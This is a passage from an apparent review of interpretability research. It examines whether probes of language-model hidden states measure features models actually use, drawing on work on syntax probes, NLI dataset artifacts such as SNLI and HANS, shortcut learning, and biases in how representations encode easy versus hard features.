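A probe may recover grammar that the model doesn't need, but it may also work out the grammar for itself. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) challenges a common argument for probing, which is that a probe given the hidden state of only one word cannot compare words, so any knowledge of sentence structure must already be in that state.

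The argument fails if a word's hidden state also identifies the words around it. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained small probes to predict a word's neighbours from its hidden state in BERT. The probes chose among 8,282 words. At the best layer for each position, they predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. For words two and three places away, the figures were 24.2% and 14.7%. From the token vectors alone, their accuracy was 6 to 12%.

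The word "the" before "walk" shows that "walk" is a noun. A probe can learn this rule from its labelled examples if the state encodes both words. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis, according to which the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that any study claiming to have found grammatical structure should first rule this out, and that none of the baselines then in use could do so, since random labels, for example, test only whether the probe memorises.

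Kunz and Kuhlmann also looked for signs that BERT stores grammatical relations in a ready-made form. If it does, a probe should need few examples to find them. They trained probes to label the relation between two words, such as subject or object, and varied the number of examples. With up to 1,024 examples, a probe on BERT's plain token vectors did better than one on the sixth layer, where the relations were easiest to recover with full training. The sixth-layer probe did better only with more examples. They suspect that probes learn the easiest clues first, such as that "the" belongs to a noun, and that these clues are clearest in the token vectors.

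Probes could rely on neighbouring words, but none of this proves that they do. In a next-token model they also have less to rely on, because a word's state can contain the following word only as a prediction. Later results on larger models fit the hypothesis without confirming it. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that syntax probes become less accurate as the two related words move further apart, just as a neighbour's identity becomes harder to recover with distance. But accuracy also fell for relations deeper in the sentence's structure, and distant relations may be harder for the model itself.

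The word's identity is an even simpler clue. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical categories may only be identifying the word, since most words nearly always belong to the same category. It proposes reversing the probe to predict the hidden state from several known properties at once, so an analyst can measure how much grammatical category adds to the prediction once the word is known.

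### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour in 32 models

If probes measured grammar that models use, models with better probing scores would presumably make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open transformers with 14 million to 8 billion parameters.

Their main probe looks for a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the subject "prints" is one link away from the verb. "Vase" stands right next to the verb but is two links away, because it depends on "prints". The probe learns a matrix B that makes distances between hidden states match distances in the tree:

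‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the states of two words and dᵢⱼ is the number of links between them. It then connects the words of a new sentence into the tree with the shortest total distance, and its score is the share of correct links it recovers. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a variant of this probe and a third one that predicts which word each word depends on.

They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", and an ungrammatical one that differs minimally, in this case by using "aggravates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

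Across the 32 models, a 10-point increase in tree score went with an increase of only 1.3 points in BLiMP score, and a relation at least this strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.117). The variant gave a similar result, and the slope for the third probe was zero. After correction for the number of tests, the relation was significant for only one of 13 types of grammatical rule, agreement between a word like "themselves" and the noun it refers to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained to predict similarities between GloVe vectors, a task unrelated to sentence structure, predicted how models handled irregular word forms comparably well.

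They found little connection within individual models either. For four difficult sets, they identified the one link that should decide the answer, such as the link from "prints" to "aggravate". They compared whether the probe found this link with whether the model preferred the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two results disagreed on 40 to 60% of the sentences for most models. Two unrelated results that were each right about half the time would disagree on about 50%.

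A much broader comparison shows a similar mismatch between probing results and behaviour. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers and codes the outcomes of 147 studies with probes. Of these 147, 85% reported that the probe recovered the target grammatical information, and the success rate hardly differed between grammatical phenomena. Behaviour varied more, with the median model on BLiMP scoring above 85% on every kind of agreement but below 75% on rules closer to meaning, such as those for quantifiers. Journals and conferences may favour positive results, which would inflate the 85%, but that would less obviously explain why the success rate was so similar across phenomena.

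### What a missing correlation shows

A sample of 32 models is too small to establish Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that probing scores do not predict grammatical behaviour at all. Their figures for the main probe imply a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, which is compatible with no relation and also with a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models belong to the same family, such as the four sizes of GPT-2, and are not independent cases.

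There may also be no correlation across models even if every model uses its syntax. All 32 might encode the links between words well enough to get most pairs right. The remaining differences in probing scores would then reflect something else, such as how closely the links fit the form that the probe assumes. The comparisons within models are stronger evidence because they use the same model on the same sentences, but they share this weakness.

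BLiMP is also an imperfect measure of grammar, because a sentence's probability depends on how common its words are and how plausible its content is, as well as on its grammar. Comparing minimally different sentences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell ordinary English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did, even in some other languages. For Swedish sentences in Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 0.83 for the probe and 0.66 for probability.

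The advantage varies with model size and grammatical rule. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) compared a similar probe with sentence probabilities on BLiMP pairs in 25 models. The probe was up to 13 points worse in small models and up to 7 points better in large ones. For some grammatical rules the probe did better in nearly every model, and for others probability did. Li and Kim infer that grammatical information in the hidden states does not always reach the output. They have not yet shown how the direction they found relates to the sentence trees that syntax probes recover.

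*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) describes one way that information in a language model can fail to reach the output. A model's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, the readout, to give every token a score. The model learns this matrix during pretraining. Less than 1% of the way through the pretraining of Pythia-1B, an open model, the state after "The keys to the cabinet" led to a higher score for "is" than for "are". When combined with the readout from the end of training, the same state gave "are" the higher score. The state already encoded that the subject was plural, but the early readout did not yet use that information correctly. This explains a gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs early in training, but it may explain little about the finished models that Agarwal and colleagues tested.

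Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the output depends on the links that the probe recovers. Larger models trained on more data tend to be better at most things, so both scores could rise together without any such dependence. Agarwal and colleagues included their control probe for this reason. Experiments that alter the hidden states could test for dependence directly, but Graichen and colleagues found that 81% of the work they reviewed was purely observational.

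## Dataset artifacts and the shortcuts models learn from them

Ravichander and colleagues chose training data in which tense could not help a model. Ordinary training data, by contrast, often contain features that help a model when they should not. A dataset artifact is a regularity that predicts a dataset's labels because of how people built the dataset. A model can learn to rely on an artifact, like the sentiment model that answers "negative" whenever a review mentions zombies.

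The best-documented artifacts are in datasets for natural language inference. To build SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs from 2015, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption, which served as the premise. The workers wrote one hypothesis for each label: entailment (true), neutral (undecided) and contradiction (false). Their instructions included this example:

- Premise: "Two dogs are running through a field."
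- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

### Telltale words in the hypotheses

A hypothesis alone should not reveal its label, since "There are animals outdoors" follows from some captions and contradicts others. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. Using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, which draws its premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, it scored 53.9% on genres seen in training and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

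To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The fraction compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It equals p(label | word) / p(label), so with three equally common labels it can't exceed 3. Each count was first raised by 100 to keep rare words from topping the list. If a word occurs only in contradictions, five occurrences become 105 out of 305, close to the one third expected with no association, while 5,000 occurrences become 5,100 out of 5,300.

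The resulting words suggest how the workers saved effort. Entailed hypotheses favoured general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral ones added details or reasons, with words like "tall", "sad" and "because". Contradictions used "nobody", "no" and also "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a photo. They also used "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Length was another clue to the label, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

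No single word explains much of the classifier's 67% accuracy. Each of the five words most associated with contradiction in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2% of the contradictory hypotheses, so the classifier must have combined many clues.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a recurrent network that started from GloVe vectors. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and it scored 69.0% on SNLI. They measured how strongly a word indicates a label by the share of the word's occurrences that are in hypotheses with that label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses they counted, always in contradictions.

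Besides telltale words, grammatical errors could also be a clue to the label. One dataset was made by a program that replaced words in a sentence with supposed paraphrases, and the bad replacements often broke the grammar. Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, but only 20% of the second. A probe for entailment could succeed on this dataset by detecting grammaticality, which pretrained models encode quite well.

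In another dataset, the network could answer from general knowledge. It judged "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false, as anyone would without reading the premise. It scored 86.6% overall, above the best published result of 80.6% for models that read both sentences. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, because a model that knows campaigns have no feelings has learned something true.

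These experiments show that the clues exist, but not that models which also read the premise rely on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test examples into easy ones, which their classifier got right without the premise, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read the premise scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. That is plausible, but the easy examples may also be easier for other reasons, such as needing only simple inferences like the one that someone playing football isn't asleep.

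*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premise only at test time and reached a more favourable verdict on transformers. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all fine-tuned on complete MultiNLI pairs, fell to about 35% accuracy, while one recurrent model stayed at 45%. The paper takes this as a sign that the transformers do not exploit clues in the hypothesis. But a model that gives every incomplete input the same label would also score about 35%, whether or not it uses those clues when the premise is present.

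### Three heuristics and the HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined shortcuts that involve both sentences. They suspected that models use three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before, and used templates to build HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The table shows the accuracy of a BERT model they fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

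| Heuristic | It treats as entailed | Example where it fails | BERT when the rule is right | BERT when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
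| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The same model scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set, which contains few pairs that would expose the problem. In the training data, lexical overlap gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261. Even those 261 cases are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis (such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care"), and a model could handle these with a second shortcut based on negation.

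People can answer most HANS examples correctly. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample, with similar accuracy when the right answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%).

BERT also seems to have had the grammatical information it needed. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet earlier work had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues infer that training on MultiNLI did too little to make BERT use this information for inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MultiNLI's size, BERT scored 100% on HANS. Some of that improvement was specific to the templates. When they left passive sentences that entail their hypothesis out of the added data, BERT got all of those wrong.

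These scores are from 2019. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) repeated the test with BERT and RoBERTa, a similarly designed model from 2019. After ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT averaged about 52% on HANS and RoBERTa 74.5%. The paper's best corrective method, which trains each model alongside a simple one that captures the shortcuts, raised these figures to 65.0% and 78.6%. RoBERTa was pretrained on roughly ten times as much text as BERT, which may explain part of its lead, although its training procedure also differed. Both models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's chat models would do.

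### Easily extracted features have an advantage

Pretraining affects which features a model adopts during fine-tuning. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why BERT would rely on word overlap when it also encodes who did what to whom. They hypothesized that which feature the model uses depends on how easily it can extract each one after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the shortcut.

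A model takes a shortcut when it predicts the label from a spurious feature, which usually accompanies the target feature that determines the label. The share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target feature measures the evidence against the shortcut. The model's error rate on test examples of this kind measures its reliance on the shortcut.

To measure how easy a feature is to extract, they use its minimum description length (MDL). Imagine sending a list of labels to someone who already has the inputs. You send the first block of labels, train a classifier on it, use that classifier's predictions to compress the next block, retrain on both blocks, and continue in this way. The cost in bits is

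MDL = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier blocks)

where yᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. If a classifier can learn the feature from a few examples, its later predictions are good and the total is small. Final accuracy would miss this, because two features can both end up at 99% when one of them takes a hundred times as many examples to learn. Lovering and colleagues let the whole model adjust while it learned each feature. Their measure therefore reflects how quickly the pretrained model learns to detect something, which may differ from what a probe can extract from its fixed hidden states.

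In the first experiment, a small recurrent network with no pretraining learned to classify sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the target feature was instead that the first and last numbers were equal, its MDL was about a thousand times that of the shortcut, and the network kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

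Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned T5, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and a recurrent network with GloVe vectors to judge whether artificial English sentences were grammatical. For example, "ever" needs a negation in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, so a model that only checks for a negation word gets the second sentence wrong. Across 20 such datasets, models needed less evidence to adopt the target feature when it was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The correlations were statistically significant, but the researchers note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. Testing that would require an experiment that changes how extractable a feature is before fine-tuning begins. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*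 (2023) extends the finding to fine-tuning that rewards a model's outputs instead of supplying labels.

If this account is right, shortcuts based on particular words are initially easier for any pretrained model to learn than the relation between two sentences, because a word's identity is available from its token vector, while the relation takes several layers to compute.

### More pretraining text shifts the preference towards grammar

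Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how the advantage of surface features changes with the amount of pretraining text. They built 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label perfectly. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 had a main verb in "-ing" and contained "the", while no sentence with label 0 had either. After fine-tuning a model on a task, they tested it on sentences that had only one of the two features. Their score is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature.

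They pretrained twelve models with RoBERTa's design, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. As a control, they checked whether the models could learn each feature when nothing competed with it. Most did so almost perfectly, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words did worse on two grammatical features.

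Even so, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface feature in the ambiguous tasks. Only RoBERTa-base favored the grammatical feature, and it still used the surface feature much of the time. When the surface feature was the presence of the word "the", RoBERTa-base usually ignored it, even though the word's presence predicted the training labels perfectly.

Models with more pretraining also needed fewer counterexamples to give up a shortcut. Warstadt and colleagues replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that supported only the grammatical feature:

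| Pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already under way at 0% |

The models therefore learned to represent grammar long before they came to prefer it. A probe could find the grammatical feature in a model that, once fine-tuned, relies on the word "the" instead. A possible explanation, based on the measure Lovering and colleagues used, is that further pretraining may keep making grammar easier to extract after accuracy has levelled off, but Warstadt and colleagues did not test this.

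The models differed in more than the amount of text. RoBERTa-base also trained on news and web pages, while the others had only Wikipedia and books, and Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller corpora. Both differences may have contributed to the change between 1 and 30 billion words. The preference also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without any counterexamples, but they had a strong preference for using title case.

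### Can masked-token pretraining protect against shortcuts?

Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, argues that pretraining on masked tokens makes models less prone to shortcuts based on single words. Suppose half the film reviews in a dataset are positive, and each review mentions either "performances" or "scenes" once. "Performances" appears in 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones. A classifier that uses only this word is right 80% of the time.

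Suppose a masked-token model has learned to predict the word "performances" as well as the rest of the review allows. It gives the word a probability of 0.8 in every positive review and 0.2 in every negative one. A classifier that uses this probability instead of the word itself is right every time, and the probability comes entirely from the context.

Chiang's general argument makes three assumptions:

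- The input can be split into a word X₁ and its context X₂.
- The word predicts the label Y well but imperfectly.
- The context determines the label completely.

If Π stands for the probabilities P(X₁ | X₂), then

I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y)

where I is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that a variable removes. The word that actually occurs is like a random draw from Π, so someone who already has Π learns nothing more about the label from the draw. Chiang also proves that some learning method can learn from Π about as fast as from the word. A network that favours easy features would then have an equally easy one that depends on the context.

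In a toy experiment with 500 possible contexts and a shortcut that was right 96% of the time, a two-layer network needed 1,953 steps to reach perfect accuracy without pretraining and 857 with it. Chiang also reports supporting evidence from hate-speech detection and the recognition of names.

The proof requires perfect estimates of how words occur in the task's own data. A model pretrained on web text estimates how they occur on the web, which may not reflect the crowd workers' frequent use of "sleeping". As Chiang acknowledges, people usually fine-tune the whole model on unmasked text and do not use Π. The model's predictions for some other word may also be more informative than Π while depending on the shortcut word. The argument does not cover overlap between premise and hypothesis, because overlap is not a property of any single word. It also applies less well to next-token models, which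 predict a word only from the text before it.

Fine-tuning can also undo whatever protection pretraining provides. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that every review containing the word "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the words whose hidden states were closest to that of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed". Chew and colleagues then had a separate classifier, trained on unbiased reviews, rate the 100 closest words before and after fine-tuning. The ratings changed by 67.4 points on average, compared with 0.09 when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on unbiased reviews. Adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained states reduced the change on the biased reviews to 2.28 points. Without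 such a penalty, an analyst who looks for negative words in the fine-tuned model will find "movie" among them.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

More recent models can learn shortcuts from sentence structure. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 relations, such as a place's country or a book's author, and each relation had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. The wording was deliberately neutral. For example, the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" might link Paris to France.

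They then tested whether the models could complete the facts, either in the relation's own pattern or in one from a different subject area. They also varied the words. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model that had already been instruction-tuned.

| Wording of the prompt | Own pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
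| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Changing the pattern lowered the model's score by 54 points, while replacing words with their opposites lowered it by one. The smaller models behaved similarly, with drops of 51 and 41 points for the original wording. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had tied each pattern to a subject area, and that the pattern can override the meaning. The low scores for random words indicate that the pattern alone was not enough to produce a high score.

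Because the wording was neutral, the models had no other way to tell which fact about Paris to supply, so relying on the pattern was a sensible response to the training data. The experiment shows that models can learn such an association from a modest amount of fine-tuning text, about 21,600 examples. It doesn't show that they would still rely on the pattern if the question were clearly worded, or that they learn similar associations in pretraining.

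Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in finished models, using sentiment prompts from a public collection of instructions. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% on patterns they classed as familiar and 48% on the others. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 69% and 36%. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that it had trained on this collection. They did not test reasoning models.

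This comparison has another problem, because a pattern counted as familiar for a given input if the model answered the original wording correctly. A model that gets a prompt right will usually still get it right after a few words are swapped for synonyms, so some gap would appear even if the pattern had no connection with a subject area.

### Several features can produce the same correct answer

"The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can recognize this by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that the second sentence reuses words from the first. Both methods give the correct answer here, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used.

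A dataset can contain an artifact that a model trained on it doesn't use. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether BERT and RoBERTa use artifacts in MultiNLI. They had a language model propose surface patterns, written as short programs that can check any sentence pair, and kept ten that were reliably associated with a label. Another language model then edited examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, they concluded that the classifier used the pattern.

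BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa only six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of the associated label were ten times as high when it was present. On two sets of film reviews, BERT used none of the 13 testable patterns. The measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit, because an edit can change more than the intended pattern and because patterns that occurred together were removed together.

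*Think Twice* (2023) found that good performance on a different dataset is an unreliable sign that a question-answering model has stopped using a shortcut, although researchers often treat it as one. The study measured reliance on a shortcut as the difference in performance between test examples where the shortcut was available and those where it was not. Methods designed to remove shortcuts often reduced this difference while accuracy on other datasets fell, and in some cases stronger reliance accompanied large gains on other datasets. One reason is that different datasets can share an artifact. Models trained on the other datasets often relied on the same shortcuts to a similar degree.

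Analyses of hidden states face the same ambiguity. In a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a direction that separates contradictions from other pairs may largely track negation in the hypothesis. Changing the hidden state along that direction could well change the model's answers, because the model uses negation, but an analyst would still be wrong to label the direction "contradiction".

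## Why broad pretraining makes the problem harder

A model trained only on film reviews can pick up shortcuts only from film reviews. A foundation model, which is pretrained on broad data and then used for many tasks, has also learned from recipes, court rulings, program code and forum arguments. Confounds could be more common in such models because their training objective is general, their hidden states are large, they encode some features more strongly than others, and their training corpus is large and secret. But broad pretraining may also make the intended concept easier to find, and the evidence from models of different sizes is mixed.

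### One objective for every kind of text

Next-token prediction rewards a feature if it improves predictions anywhere in the corpus. A feature that reduces the loss by one bit on one token in 10,000 lowers the average loss by only 0.0001 bits. But a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, like that of Olmo 3, contains 590 million tokens on which the feature helps, which gives the model plenty of examples to learn it from. Training a model only to judge sentiment provides no comparable reward for encoding the indentation of Python code or the dates of a king's reign. The more features a foundation model's hidden states encode, the more likely it is that one of them happens to correlate with sentiment in an analyst's dataset.

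This argument assumes that the loss really does act on such features. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tested this for 12 properties of words and short word sequences, including part of speech, type of name and frequency. They used two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 points during pretraining. At each point, they trained linear probes for a property at every layer and took the directions that the probes' weights define. They also computed the gradient g, which gives the change in next-token loss for a small change in each number of the hidden state. The share of the gradient that lies along the probe's directions is

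π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

where U contains k perpendicular directions of length one that span the probe's directions, and the sums run over sampled tokens. In a space of d dimensions, k random directions capture a share of k/d on average. For 16 directions out of 2,048 that is 0.8%, so a share of 3.1% would be four times what chance predicts. Wang and colleagues take the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, which is 2 in the example, and subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. They call the difference Concept Energy. A positive value means that the loss is more sensitive to the property than to directions that merely help a probe memorise words.

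In the larger model, 59% of the measurements were positive over the first 32 training steps, and 90% from step 64 to the end of training at step 143,000. The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. Pretraining therefore seems to put pressure on how the models represent grammar, names and word frequency, even though none of them is part of its objective.

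Concept Energy then fell for part of speech and broad noun categories, although it stayed above zero. Decodability generally kept rising or levelled off. A high probing score in a finished model is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive the loss still is to the property. Any confound in the probe also affects the method's results. For example, if a part-of-speech probe partly tracks word endings, some of the measured sensitivity is to endings.

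The pretraining objective rewards more features than a model can keep. When Ravichander and colleagues shrank the hidden state, the letter "c", which was useless for the task, became harder to detect. But foundation models have large hidden states, which cause a separate problem.

### Separating 750 points in 5,120 dimensions

A hidden state in LLaMA-2-13B, a model Meta released in 2023, has 5,120 numbers. Suppose an analyst trains a linear probe on 750 labelled statements. To classify all of them correctly, it is enough to find weights w and a number b such that

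w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every statement i, where yᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. This gives 750 equations with 5,121 unknowns. If the hidden states are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on, the equations never conflict. They have a solution whatever the labels are.

A hyperplane (the counterpart of a flat plane in a space of many dimensions) can split n points in d dimensions in every possible way as long as n is at most d + 1. There are 2⁷⁵⁰, or about 10²²⁶, ways to label 750 statements, and a linear probe can fit every one of them perfectly because it has 4,371 more unknowns than there are statements. Above d + 1 points, the share of possible labellings that a hyperplane can produce falls slowly, and it is still exactly half at 10,242 statements.

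Held-out testing guards against this kind of memorisation. A probe that memorised random labels would be right about half the time on 250 new statements, give or take three percentage points, so a score of 95% could not be luck. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, so high dimension alone did not produce a probe that worked on new data. With the pretrained weights, AUROC was 1.0 for all four probes.

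Splitting a small balanced dataset takes care. Suppose ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If the training set contains all five true ones and three of the false ones, the test set contains only the other two false ones. A probe that has learned to predict "true" for statements that mention India will score below chance on these, even though the hidden states don't encode truth backwards.

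Held-out testing doesn't reveal a confound that is also present in the test set, and high dimension arguably makes this worse by leaving room for many weak cues. Suppose 100 features each agree with the truth label in 60% of statements, and their errors are independent. An analyst checking them one at a time would probably not worry about any of them. But a probe that takes a majority vote of all 100 is right about 98% of the time, on both training and test data. Real cues overlap, so the actual accuracy would be lower. The classifier that reached 67% on SNLI without the premises combined weak cues in the same way.

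### Easy features take up most of the hidden state

Many methods for analysing hidden states treat the features that cause the most variation as the most important. Lampinen and colleagues tested this assumption in their small networks, which had to output an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four others was odd). Each feature had its own output, so both mattered equally to the network's behaviour.

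To measure how strongly the network encoded a feature, they calculated how much of the variation in its hidden states the feature explains:

R² = 1 − Σ‖W f(I) − φ(I)‖² / Σ‖φ(I)‖²

Here φ(I) is the hidden state for input I minus the average state, f(I) is the value of the feature, and W gives the best linear prediction of the state from that value. They fitted W on one set of inputs and calculated R² on another. In a follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues reported that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's contribution kept growing long after the network had mastered it, particularly while the network was learning the hard one.

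An analyst could easily miss the hard feature, because plots of hidden states often show only the first two principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the states vary most. In these networks, those two components reflect only the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into even later components.

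Yet the network used both features. For each feature, the researchers calculated the difference between the predicted hidden states with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every input without affecting the other answer, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature's answer flipped with a smaller change because that feature accounted for less of the variation in the hidden states.

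The order in which networks learn features explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods leave different traces in the hidden state, and a regression on the final answer captures only some of them. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted the variation due to every pattern of its four inputs.

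How often a feature appears in training also affects how much of the variation in a network's representations it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in half of the examples and the other in a tenth. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rarer features explained less of the variation. In transformers, features that the model had to output later in a sequence also explained less. These differences are unrelated to how much each feature matters to the task.

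These biases can mislead anyone comparing two models. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, measures the distance between a network's hidden states for every pair of inputs, then compares the pattern of distances with another network's. By this measure, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some cases, two networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Two language models could likewise look similar because both encode simple features strongly, even if they differ in the computations an analyst cares about.

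The biases also affect probes. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' hidden states to predict a label that matched the easy and hard features equally often. When both features predicted the label well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

These were small networks trained on artificial tasks with statistically independent features, so applying the results to foundation models is an extrapolation. Lampinen and colleagues found no large effect of parameter count within the range they tested, although deeper networks had a somewhat larger bias. They also found exceptions to the bias. One common training method slightly favoured the hard feature when combined with moderate dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. One type of image network encoded shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. A strongly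 encoded feature does contribute to the output, but an analyst who looks no further may miss other features that contribute just as much.

### A corpus that nobody can check

An analyst has to suspect a correlation before controlling for it. With SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues could count how often each word occurred with each label. The same method fails on a pretraining corpus, even a public one, because nobody has labelled its trillions of words for truth, sincerity or sound reasoning. There are also too many combinations to check, since ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs and a correlation within any pair might matter to some probe.

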